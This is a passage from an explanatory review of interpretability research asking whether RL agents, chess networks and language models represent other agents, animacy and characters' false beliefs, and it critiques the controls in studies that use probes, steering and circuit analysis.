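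The study therefore meets both requirements. But the network is the only agent in the game and the boxes are inert, so the results concern how a network represents its own future actions and their effects on objects, not how it represents other agents.

Cao (2026), in the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, adapted the method to two players. Both start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid, and each must reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. Each is given only its own goal, and both lose points if they collide in a corridor. Cao trained a probe to predict the partner's corridor from a player's activations and scored it with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The probe scored 0.344 at the start of an episode, close to the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

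It looks as if the player is working out what its partner wants, though after five steps the partner may already be at the mouth of its corridor. A probe given only the partner's position might therefore do nearly as well. Cao doesn't report that probe's accuracy, which would serve as the floor for U. With a ceiling of 1, U would be about 0.81 if the floor were 0.50, but 0.35 if it were 0.85. The floor probe should also be given the player's own goal, because the partners are supposed to end up in different corridors.

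Cao then added the probe's direction for a given corridor to a player's activations mid-episode. The player's next action became slightly more or less likely, but its route didn't change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, 1.35 times as large. Cao thinks the probe probably found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but isn't the one the network uses to choose a move. Another possibility is that the player saw its partner again a moment later and corrected the false information, or that the network may not have used what the probe found.

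Both players also ran on the same network with the same settings, which Cao calls a "massive confound". Each player's network therefore already contained its partner's exact habits. Pairing a player with a separately trained partner would be a much better test.

Even a clean result would not have shown that the network distinguishes agents from inert things. If a crate slid up one of the corridors on a conveyor belt, the player would have just as much reason to encode where it was going. The probe could read a destination from the network, which a goal-based forecast would need, but the study doesn't establish any of the four claims. When Cao tried to scale up by training two players on ordinary Sokoban levels, one solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner, which shows that a shared task doesn't always require a model of the partner.

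In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three players to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. A linear probe on the first hidden layer of one player's network was 50–70% accurate at predicting which landmark another player would end up covering, where chance is 33%. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, the 14 numbers giving the player's speed and everyone's position. That probe did worse, so the network had evidently made the information easier to read.

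But a linear probe can't compute distances from coordinates, and the landmark nearest a player is an obvious guess at where that player is going. The hidden layer might have computed only these distances, and nothing about goals. A baseline that included the distance from each player to each landmark would test this.

Matiisen and colleagues also tested players with new partners. Under the standard training method, each player had come to favour certain landmarks, and one went to landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes. They paired that player with two simple programs that each always went to a fixed landmark. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was the free one, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was. The player had learned a division of labour that worked with its old partners, rather than learning to see where the others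 were going and take the remaining landmark. Shuffling the players' order in every training episode made the players much more adaptable, and the probe results come from players trained this way.

### Activity that two agents share

One can record from two agents at once and look for what their activity has in common, without choosing a variable beforehand. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025), Zhang, Phi and colleagues did this with pairs of mice and then with pairs of artificial agents.

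Write X for the recording from one mouse and Y for the recording from the other, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. The method looks for a set of weights w on the first mouse's neurons and a set v on the second's, each of length 1, that make the covariance

cov(Xw, Yv)

as large as possible. That pair of weighted sums is the first shared dimension. The method then finds further pairs at right angles to those already found. To count as shared, a dimension had to beat nearly all of the values that came out when the experimenters shifted one recording in time relative to the other. Whatever remained was unique to each mouse.

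The recordings came from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. When mice were free to interact, they shared about 30% of the variation in activity among neurons that inhibit others, and about 5% among neurons that excite others. This shared variation disappeared when a divider separated the mice. It also carried information about the partner's independent behaviour, not just about movements that the two mice coordinated.

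For the artificial version, Zhang and colleagues trained an "explorer" that earned rewards for reaching new tiles and a "chaser" that earned rewards for running into it. Unlike Cao's players, the two had separate networks. Shared dimensions appeared as the chaser learned to chase. Agents with no reward for collisions had almost no shared dimensions, even when the experimenters gave them the same view of each other, so the shared activity didn't come just from looking at the same scene. The experimenters also checked that it didn't come from both agents making the same moves.

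They then removed the chaser's top ten shared dimensions before its network chose each action. The chaser hit the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of variation at random, which is the stricter kind of control, had no significant effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the chaser used the information in those dimensions.

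The chaser's network could covary with the explorer's without modeling the explorer as an agent. To chase anything, a network needs to track where the target is and which way it is moving. The explorer's network also tracks its own movements, so the two networks' activity will covary. Suppose the experimenters recorded an explorer's run and played it back to the chaser. The recording would be inert, because it couldn't react to anything. The chaser would still follow it, and the chaser's activity would probably still covary with the activity the explorer's network produced during the original run.

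None of the controls replaced the explorer with an inert target, such as a rolling ball. If removing the same ten dimensions also ruined the chaser's pursuit of a ball, those dimensions would be used for chasing in general rather than for representing agents. If the chaser could still catch the ball, that would be evidence for separate machinery, the most demanding of the four claims. Without this test, the study shows that a network depends on information about its partner, but not that it depends on a distinction between agents and inert things.

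UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, a summary from the researchers' own university, goes further, calling the removal experiment direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive" social interactions. But the experimenters removed the synchrony and the information about the explorer together, so they can't tell which the chaser needed. They also ran the experiment only in artificial agents, because removing such patterns from a mouse is not yet practical.

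### What chess networks encode about the opponent

A chess player has to account for an opponent who wants to win. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network also plays well alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that the network considers future moves without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

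Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position, such as where one piece stood, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. When they did this for the square where the player's third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. Copying the activations for the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect.

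*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer sequences of moves. The third, fifth and seventh moves, all the player's own, affected the choice of the first. Probes also found information about where the opponent's moves would land, but copying activations on those squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too.

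Leela might seem to plan its own moves and ignore its opponent's, but there is a simpler explanation, which Jenner and colleagues mention. A move m is only as good as the opponent's best reply r allows:

V(m) = min over r of V(m, r).

Erasing the opponent's best reply from the network can make your first move look better but never worse. For example, if one reply leaves you three points ahead and the other leaves you five ahead, the opponent will choose the first, so your move is worth three. If an experimenter erases that reply, your move appears to be worth five. The experimenters, however, looked for a drop in the odds that Leela would play the first move. A better test would use a tempting capture that Leela avoids because of a strong reply. If Leela takes the piece once the experimenter has erased that reply, it was using a forecast of its opponent's move.

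A probe's accuracy at predicting where the opponent's reply will land should also be compared with that of always guessing the square the player has just moved to. That guess is right in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Leela also learned by playing against itself, so it could have learned its opponent's habits without representing a goal, as could the Rocket League model, which saw only one bot's driving. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Leela uses an opponent's goal to predict its moves. A test would need opponents with a different goal, such as a quick draw.

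A network can compute the right forecast and still output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was preferred at a middle layer, but the final output was another move, usually a quieter one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from a preference for safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A network could likewise compute that a mouse will go round the wall and still forecast that it will carry on straight, because most things do. Wrong forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent goals.

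Skill belongs to the player rather than the position. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games between people. Strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so information about the players' skill helps with this prediction. A probe on the larger model classified White as strong or weak with 90.5% accuracy, leaving out players in between. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on an untrained model with random weights. With that score as the floor and a ceiling of 1, U is 0.69. A floor based on obvious signs of weakness, such as pieces given away for nothing, might be higher.

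Karvonen then derived a "skill" direction by comparing activations from high-skill and low-skill games. The model played against a chess program on its lowest setting, starting from positions reached by 20 random moves. It won 16.7% of games normally, 43.2% with the skill direction added and 5.9% with it subtracted. Subtracting the direction could have lowered the win rate just by disrupting the model's computation, but it's hard to see how a random disruption could raise it so much. Karvonen suggests that the model had treated the random moves as evidence of weak players and played at that level.

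This study comes closer than the others to showing that a network's output depends on its representation of an agent. Skill is a trait that makes sense only for something trying to win. The same model also encodes the pieces, which are inert. Probes for the board were most accurate at layer 12 of 16, while probes for skill were most accurate at the last layer. This difference is weak evidence that the model processes the two separately, because probes for skill also improved with depth in the untrained models.

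However, the intervention changed how well the model itself played, not how it treated its opponent. Online players usually meet others of similar strength, so the skill direction probably mixes the two players' skill. To separate them, one could train a probe on games between unequal players and raise only the opponent's encoded skill. The model should then predict better moves for the opponent while its own play stays the same.

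## Testing whether language models treat animate nouns differently

A language model trained on text can't observe motion, so it must learn any distinction it makes between agents and inert things from how people write about them. Researchers have mostly looked for this distinction in how models treat animate nouns, the words for people and animals.

### Which nouns fit which verbs

English gives few direct clues to whether a noun is animate. In several languages animacy imposes hard constraints on grammar, as Gregorio, Gay and colleagues (2025) note in *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures*. But nothing in the form of the English words "sailor" and "oar" shows which one refers to a living thing. The difference appears mainly in the verbs and adjectives used with them, such as "complain", which fits "sailor" but not "oar". A model could learn this pattern as a general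 rule about living things or as a long list of words that occur together.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, all now old. The first test used pairs of passive sentences such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". The models gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time, while people preferred it 86% of the time. On active sentences, some models did better than people.

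A list of word pairings would be enough for that test, so Hanna and colleagues also used stories in which an object comes to life. In one, a nurse consoles an oar that has been in a boating accident. They measured the model's surprisal at each word w,

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the text so far),

so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. An earlier study had recorded the N400, a brain response that grows when a word doesn't fit, while people listened to the same stories in Dutch. The first mention of the oar surprised people more than a sailor in its place, but by the third mention the difference had gone. The models' surprisal also fell steeply. For most of them, though, a significant difference remained at the third mention, and only the largest adapted as fully as people.

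A model could assign "oar" a higher probability just because the word keeps coming up. Another set of 60 stories avoided this by ending with an adjective that was new to the story. After a story about a diamond that talks and likes to eat erasers, the models gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable" as a description of the diamond. Without the story, they gave "valuable" the higher probability.

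In very short contexts the models adapted less reliably. *Language models' processing of animacy*, a poster on the same research, lists the most likely next words for several openings. For firewood that "replied", they included "helpful" and "happy", which suit an animate being. But they included "ring" for a telephone that "waited" and "narrow" for a road that "gulped", which suit the ordinary objects.

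Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, gave similar tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models in the form of questions. The models rated their surprise at each story from 0 to 30, and the ratings followed much the same pattern as the human brain responses. But a rating only shows how a model answers a question about surprise. As S.M.'s case suggested, that answer may not reflect what the model uses to predict the next word.

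Two of the sentence pairs that Ranaldi and colleagues print also show how loosely such tests use the word "animate". The answer key accepts "The glove was noticed by some woman" and rejects "The glove was noticed by some mouse". A mouse is alive and can notice a glove, so the key is based on whether the noun refers to a person, not on whether it is animate.

### Searching for an animacy circuit

To find out what happens inside a model, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a circuit, the subset of a network's connections that carries a particular behaviour. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the verb:

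- "The victim was examined by the"
- "The victim was blinded by the"

The first needs a person, such as a doctor, and the second an inanimate cause, such as a flash. The researchers built 20,000 pairs using nouns and verbs from a language model. They had 9,532 left after removing implausible sentences and words that some of the models split into pieces.

No single next word is correct, so Punzo and colleagues compared two lists of up to 450 nouns each. List A contains words for people, such as "officer" and "author", and list I contains words for events, substances, artefacts and other inanimate things. A network gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For an unfinished sentence x, the average logit difference is

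L(x) = (1/|A|) Σ logit(a | x) − (1/|I|) Σ logit(i | x),

where the first sum runs over the nouns a in A and the second over the nouns i in I. A model solves a pair if L is positive for "examined" and negative for "blinded".

The four models tested solved 45–50% of pairs, against 25% for random guessing. A model that ignored the verb would solve none, because both sentences would get the same L. But a model that scores +2 for "examined" and +0.5 for "blinded" also fails the pair, even though the verb has moved its preference in the right direction. The sentences are also less clear-cut than the scoring implies. For example, "The appeal was blocked by the" is scored as calling for an inanimate noun, but judges can block appeals too.

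Punzo and colleagues searched for the circuit using only the pairs that each model had solved, so their results say nothing about why models fail. Each connection in the network runs from one component to a later one. Write z for what a component sends along the connection when the model reads "examined", and z′ for what it sends when the model reads "blinded". The connection's score is

(z′ − z) · (average sensitivity),

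where the sensitivity is how strongly the result depends on what arrives there, averaged over several steps between the two sentences. A connection therefore scores highly if it carries something different for the two verbs and the difference matters to the output.

The scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them with a causal intervention. They ran the model on "blinded" while copying in the activations from "examined" along the highest-scoring connections. The share of the effect that this restores is

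F = (L_patched − L_blinded) / (L_examined − L_blinded).

If L is +1 for "examined" and −1 for "blinded", and copying raises the −1 to +0.7, then F is 1.7/2, or 85%. For each model, Punzo and colleagues chose the smallest circuit they tried whose average F was at least 85%.

| Model | Pairs solved | Connections in the circuit | Effect restored | Effect left after cutting the top 20 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
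| GPT-2 Small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 86% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 92% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 88% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 86% | 1.5% |

Qwen's circuit contains only 1.74% of the model's connections, while the other three circuits contain 7–13% of theirs. But Qwen has so many connections that its circuit is still about nine times the size of GPT-2's. Random sets of connections of the same size restored almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the search on different samples of pairs, the circuits overlapped by at least 80%.

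### What the circuit carries

Feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately, matter most in all four models. The first is especially important, though it contributes little directly to the final choice. Later ones shift the output towards words for people or words for things. Attention heads seem mostly to move information along the sentence. In Llama, the information appears to pass from the verb to "by" and then to "the", where the model has to predict the noun.

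The activations entering the first layer separate verbs that call for people from verbs that call for inanimate causes, before the network has combined the verb with any other word. The circuit may therefore be using a fact about the verb ("examined" goes with people) to favor certain nouns. That would produce the right answers without the model representing anything about the person doing the examining.

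Punzo and colleagues cut connections by replacing what each one carries with what it would carry for the other verb. Cutting the top 20 almost eliminated the effect, while at least 58% of it remained when they cut other sets of 20 from the next 180 in the ranking. They conclude that the top 20 form a necessary core. That is true for this task, but it doesn't show that the core is specific to animacy. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first feed-forward layer, so replacing what it carries is close to changing the verb in the input from "examined" to "blinded". Almost any prediction that depends on the verb might then fail.

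A dissociation, like that in patients who lose knowledge of living things, would be better evidence. One could cut the top 20 connections for animacy and test whether the model still distinguishes verbs that call for food from verbs that call for vehicles, as in "The boy ate the" and "The boy drove the". If it did, the core would look much more specialised.

### How far the circuit transfers

Punzo and colleagues then tested the original circuits on new material. They first changed the sentences, then replaced the common nouns with names, and finally did both. Names of people counted as animate, and names of places, products and organisations as inanimate. The figures are percentages of correct preferences.

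| Model | New sentences: whole model | New sentences: circuit | Names: circuit | Both: whole model | Both: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 95 | 69 | 86 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 | 91 | 89 | 94 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 70 | 83 | 84 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84 | 33 | 79 | 94 | 52 |

(The whole models score 100% on names alone, because the researchers kept only the pairs that each one had solved.)

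All 1,000 new sentences in the first test call for an animate noun, as in "Amanda was respected by some", so a circuit that preferred people after every verb would score 100%. This makes the test weaker evidence than it looks, though Punzo and colleagues read it as a success for every model but Qwen. GPT-2's circuit scored 95% on these sentences with common nouns and 5% with names, though only the last word of each sentence and the lists of nouns had changed. That looks more like a fixed preference for one list over the other than a response to the verbs.

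The test with names alone is more informative because it kept both kinds of verb. The circuits restored 53% of the effect in GPT-2, 60% in Qwen, 79% in Gemma and 91% in Llama. When the researchers searched for a new circuit using names, they found one that shared many connections with the original, including 1,272 of its 1,358 connections in Llama. The models therefore seem to use some of the same connections for "officer" and for people's names, but Punzo and colleagues rightly don't describe these as a universal animacy circuit.

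### Active or passive?

Animacy also affects how people arrange a sentence. In Li, Cong and Francis (2025), *Beyond Binary Animacy*, five English speakers described pictures of one thing acting on another. When both were animate, 96% of the descriptions were passive, such as "the man who's being punched by the woman". When only the one acting was animate, passives fell to 63%, and active descriptions such as "the sandbag that the woman is punching" became much more common.

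The researchers then gave four small language models 384 pairs of active and passive sentences and checked which sentence in each pair had lower surprisal. DistilGPT-2's choices correlated with people's across the four combinations of animate and inanimate nouns (0.98, though from only four points). GPT-Neo tended to show the opposite pattern, and BERT-base chose passives almost regardless of animacy.

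To see whether DistilGPT-2 could have copied the pattern from its training text, the researchers searched more than 8,000 sentences from a public reconstruction of the text used to train GPT-2. Only about 107 contained the right kind of clause. Passives made up a fifth of the clauses in which both nouns were animate and a fifth of those in which only the doer was. The sample showed no sign of the pattern, and the researchers concluded that training data alone can't explain the models' sensitivity. But only five of the clauses had two animate nouns, which is too few to rule much out. A model could also learn the preference from ordinary passive sentences, which the search left out.

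The same three researchers later studied the internals of GPT-2 Small in *Mechanistic interpretability of Animacy effects on structure choice in GPT-2* (2026). According to Punzo and colleagues, they identified attention heads that carry animacy's effect on the choice between active and passive. Attention heads matter less in the circuits Punzo and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Choosing a phrasing may require comparing two nouns in different parts of the sentence, which attention heads are suited to do.

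Even in people, animacy may affect phrasing only indirectly. *Mapping Concepts Onto Linguistic Structure* (Fukumura, 2026) describes recent research suggesting that animacy influences how speakers fit roles, such as who acts and who is acted on, into a sentence. The heads in GPT-2 might likewise carry information about these roles rather than about animacy itself. To test this, an experimenter could keep both nouns animate and swap who punches whom.

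### From animate nouns to agents

Punzo and colleagues chose words for people to contrast intentional agents with inanimate causes. But an officer also differs from a storm in being a person and in being alive, and their circuit could track any of these differences. It could also track which verbs tend to occur near job titles. Averaging over hundreds of nouns keeps a single familiar phrase, such as "examined by the doctor", from determining the result, but it doesn't remove an association between "examined" and job titles in general.

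Word embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise which words a word tends to appear near, would be a useful baseline. Vivian Li (2025) derived animacy rankings from embeddings and compared them with human ratings in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*. If embeddings of the verb and the candidate nouns predicted the preferences as well as the full network did, there would be little reason to think the network was using more than the information in those embeddings.

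The stories about oars and diamonds control for the noun, since they use the same word whether or not the object acts alive. But the oar becomes alive and acquires goals at the same time. A stronger test would separate the two, using robots and companies, which can pursue goals without being alive, and storms and puppets, which can look purposeful without having goals. If it counted organisations as inanimate, as the test with names did, it would mark a model wrong for treating a company as an agent.

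Researchers could write each story so that something meets an obstacle, then ask the model what happens next. If a robot searching for survivors finds a corridor blocked, the model should predict that it will try another. If the same robot is switched off and lying on a runaway trolley, the model should predict that it will hit whatever is blocking the corridor. Other stories could use a nurse who is either walking down the corridor or lying unconscious on the trolley, or a puppet that either hangs from strings or has come to life. The model should also predict that a company facing an import ban will look for another way to sell its goods, but not that a storm will look for another way round a mountain.

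A probe trained to separate the walking nurse from a rolling crate should then group the other characters differently depending on what it has found:

| What the probe has found | What it should group with the walking nurse |
|---|---|
| Words for people | The unconscious nurse |
| Living things | The unconscious nurse and a sleeping dog |
| Nouns that often occur with verbs of action | The unconscious nurse, the company and possibly the storm |
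| Agents | The searching robot, the company and the living puppet |

If the last pattern appeared, the experimenter could copy the activations along the probe's direction from the story about the switched-off robot into the story about the searching robot. The model should then predict that the searching robot will run into the obstacle. The same change should make the model predict that the company will give up its sales, even though no company appeared in the probe's training data.

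## Testing whether language models keep characters' beliefs apart from facts

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk because a customer asked for it. While she isn't looking, a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The pitcher now contains almond milk, but Noor still thinks it contains oat milk. To answer questions about both the milk and her belief, a reader needs two records, one of what the pitcher contains and one of what Noor last learned about it. The swap should change only the record of the pitcher, unless Noor sees it, in which case both should change. A model with a single record will get at least one of the questions wrong whenever Noor is mistaken. It may also mispredict what she does next, since she will use the milk if she thinks it is the right kind.

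A language model could keep separate records of a character's belief and the facts without treating minds differently from inert things. Suppose Noor had stuck an "oat" label on the pitcher. After the swap, the label would be out of date just as her belief is, and a reader would again need two records, one for the label and one for the pitcher's contents. A test therefore has to check whether the model keeps both records and whether it handles Noor's belief differently from the label.

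### Scores from 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download. In each of their 192 passages, a character such as John puts an object in one place, say a book in a box. Someone else moves it to a basket while John is either present or away. The passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

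log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket).

The log odds should be positive if John was away and negative if he was there. Every passage names each place twice, and the order varies, so a model can't succeed by repeating the place it read last.

Fourteen of the models reliably favoured the box more when John had been away. The best model scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Scores rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in model size. The sample left out the strongest commercial models, so these scores are a poor guide to the best that language models can do.

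Both people and models chose the box more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". Trott and colleagues suggest that writers tend to use "John thinks" when John may be wrong, so the verb alone is a hint of a mistake. The verb's effect on people fell in the middle of the range for the models. Whether John had seen the move affected people more than it affected any model. Judging by these models, patterns in text could therefore explain people's response to the verb but not their response to what John saw.

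The verb effect illustrates a common objection, that models pass false-belief tests by using word statistics and not by working out what anyone believes. In one sense the objection is obviously right, because a model trained only on text has nothing else to learn from. The version worth testing is that a shallow pattern, such as a word like "thinks" or a familiar story in which somebody leaves the room, might be enough to produce the right answer.

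At least one model's performance on false-belief passages depended heavily on the verb. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed OLMo 2 13B, one of the best performers, through its training. At the end of its main training on text, it beat chance on these passages only if they ended with "thinks". It scored below chance with "looks for", the version about what John will do. Later training on instructions and human preferences improved its performance markedly.

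Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was. OLMo's answers still shifted towards the old location when the other character had missed the move. The model seems to have detected that someone was unaware of the move without reliably tracking who.

### Belief probes

Noor's story comes from BigToM, a collection that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They studied two older models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Each model read a story followed by a statement about the milk. The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it true.

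| What Noor sees | Statement | True of the pitcher? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| The swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Not the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Not the swap | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Whether the statement is true of the pitcher depends only on which milk it names, but whether Noor would agree depends on the combination of the milk named and what she saw. No linear rule that adds up those two facts can get more than three of the four rows right. Many of Mistral's heads predicted the facts well. Most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's beliefs, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. That is not far above the 75% for three correct rows, but it suggests that the network had already combined what Noor saw with the milk named in the statement. Keeping track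 of the label would also require a model to combine the statement with whether anybody had replaced the label, so a probe like this doesn't test specifically for representations of minds.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the models by adding probe directions to the most informative heads. The combined direction in the table points towards "true according to Noor but not in fact". The figures are the percentages of questions about characters' beliefs that the models answered correctly.

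| Model and direction added | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards the character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from the facts | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, combined | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
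| DeepSeek, combined | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral improved substantially. DeepSeek got many more false-belief questions right, but it also got more true-belief questions wrong, so its score on complete pairs was slightly lower than with a random direction. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that characters are mistaken. The last column is therefore the most informative one in experiments of this kind.

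The combined direction, which Zhu and colleagues found using belief questions, also improved Mistral's predictions of what mistaken characters would do, raising its accuracy from 30% to 40%. Its accuracy for informed characters fell only from 92% to 90%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to more families and sizes of model. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions represented beliefs better. But the representations of characters' beliefs shifted with changes to the prompt that should have made no difference, while the representations of the facts stayed fairly stable.

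Models that take video as well as text have similar heads. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a grid world with three rooms and two characters, in which a closed door keeps one character from seeing what the other does. They trained probes on LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, and the probes for many heads from the middle layers onwards separated correct from incorrect examples. An example could be incorrect because the video showed the wrong point of view or because the stated belief didn't follow from it. Some heads may therefore have detected only a mismatch between the video and the text.

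Steering helped these models less than the size of the gains suggests. It raised the share of stories for which LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The model scored so low before steering because it nearly always gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. For Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report 60.4% on open-door stories, 97.4% on closed-door stories and 31.2% on both together. These figures can't all be right if every story had both versions, because the two separate scores imply a joint score of at least 57.8%.

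Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o without examining its internals. It got every false-belief story right when it had both video and text, but only 6.2% right when the door was open and the character knew the truth. It had apparently learned that characters in such stories are mistaken, which is the kind of shallow pattern the word-statistics objection describes.

### The lookback mechanism

Probes can show that a model has information about a belief, but not how the model gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces those steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes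 the bottle contains.

The model reads the story before it reaches the question, so it can't know which fact it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that it leaves tags behind and looks them up later. This works like a cloakroom, where half of a numbered ticket stays with the coat and the other half goes to the guest. The model answers the question about Carla's cup in four steps:

1. It tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a "first" tag, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a "second" tag.
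2. It copies the tags of the character and object to the drink. The activations at the word "coffee" now hold "second character" and "second object" as well as coffee's own tag, "second drink".
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it copies their tags to the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear. Attention heads find the drink with matching tags and bring back its tag, "second drink".
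4. Attention heads use that tag to find the word itself, "coffee".

To test these steps, the researchers copied activations from one story into another, using 80 pairs of stories for each test. One test covered the last two steps. In the story they copied from, Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the end of that prompt into the same place in the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the word had already arrived there. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The copied activations carried the tag "first drink", which the model used to retrieve the first drink in the coffee story.

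| What the researchers copied into the coffee story | Layers | New answer | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects from a story with their order reversed, while holding the drinks' activations fixed | 20–34 | Beer | 1 |
| Each drink's activations from a story with the same two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | Beer | 2 |
| The end of the prompt from the tea story | 34–52 | Beer | 3 |
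| The end of the prompt from the tea story | After 56 | Tea | 4 |

Another lookup covers what one character can see another do. Adding to the story that Carla can observe Bob's actions should change the answer about what she believes is in the bottle from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, then uses it at later words to fetch information about the observed character.

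They tested this by copying activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which she can't. Copying only the activations of the sentence about seeing made the model attribute the missing knowledge to her at layers 10 to 23. Copying only those of the question and answer had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both together worked. This is what should happen if the model looks up the knowledge by matching information in the sentence about seeing with information in the question and answer, because changing only one makes them differ. The researchers are less certain what this lookup retrieves, but their results are consistent with it retrieving the tag of the character who is seen.

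Unlike Noor, no character in these stories is mistaken. Each either knows what a container holds or doesn't. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with BigToM, which does include mistaken characters. Their prompt explained the rules, for example that characters form beliefs only about things they do themselves or can observe. Even with that help, many smaller models did badly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was correct on only 31% of the stories with sentences about seeing, while the 70B model was correct on 92%.

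The tags are not specific to minds either. "First character" marks order of appearance, and the same procedure could work for two security cameras, one pointed at the bottle and the other at the cup. If one camera also received the other's pictures, its recording would then include the missing drink, just as Carla's knowledge does.

### One store for beliefs and facts

A prompt can state a belief that contradicts a fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts like this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* to find where three 7B models from different families keep belief and fact apart. They searched for small sets of directions in the activations that would change the model's answer when copied from one prompt to another.

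One set of directions holds the colour. Copying this set from a prompt with a different colour changes the model's answer to that colour, whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality. The effect carried over from one kind of question to the other at 89–95% of full strength, so these directions don't encode whether the colour is a belief or a fact. Other directions, found at the question, determine which colour the model retrieves. When Steele and colleagues copied these from a question about Anna into a question about reality, the model switched to the colour that Anna believed was true in the second prompt, not the colour from the first.

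These models keep separate records of characters' beliefs and of the facts, store both in the same format, and select between them when asked a question. The directions that select beliefs are nearly unrelated to those that select facts, but this separation may not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues report that a companion paper found the same arrangement for fiction, the past and things that might have happened, so "according to Anna" may work much like "in the film" or "last year". They also conjecture that the same store holds the contents of pictures, in which case the models would treat Noor's label much like her belief.

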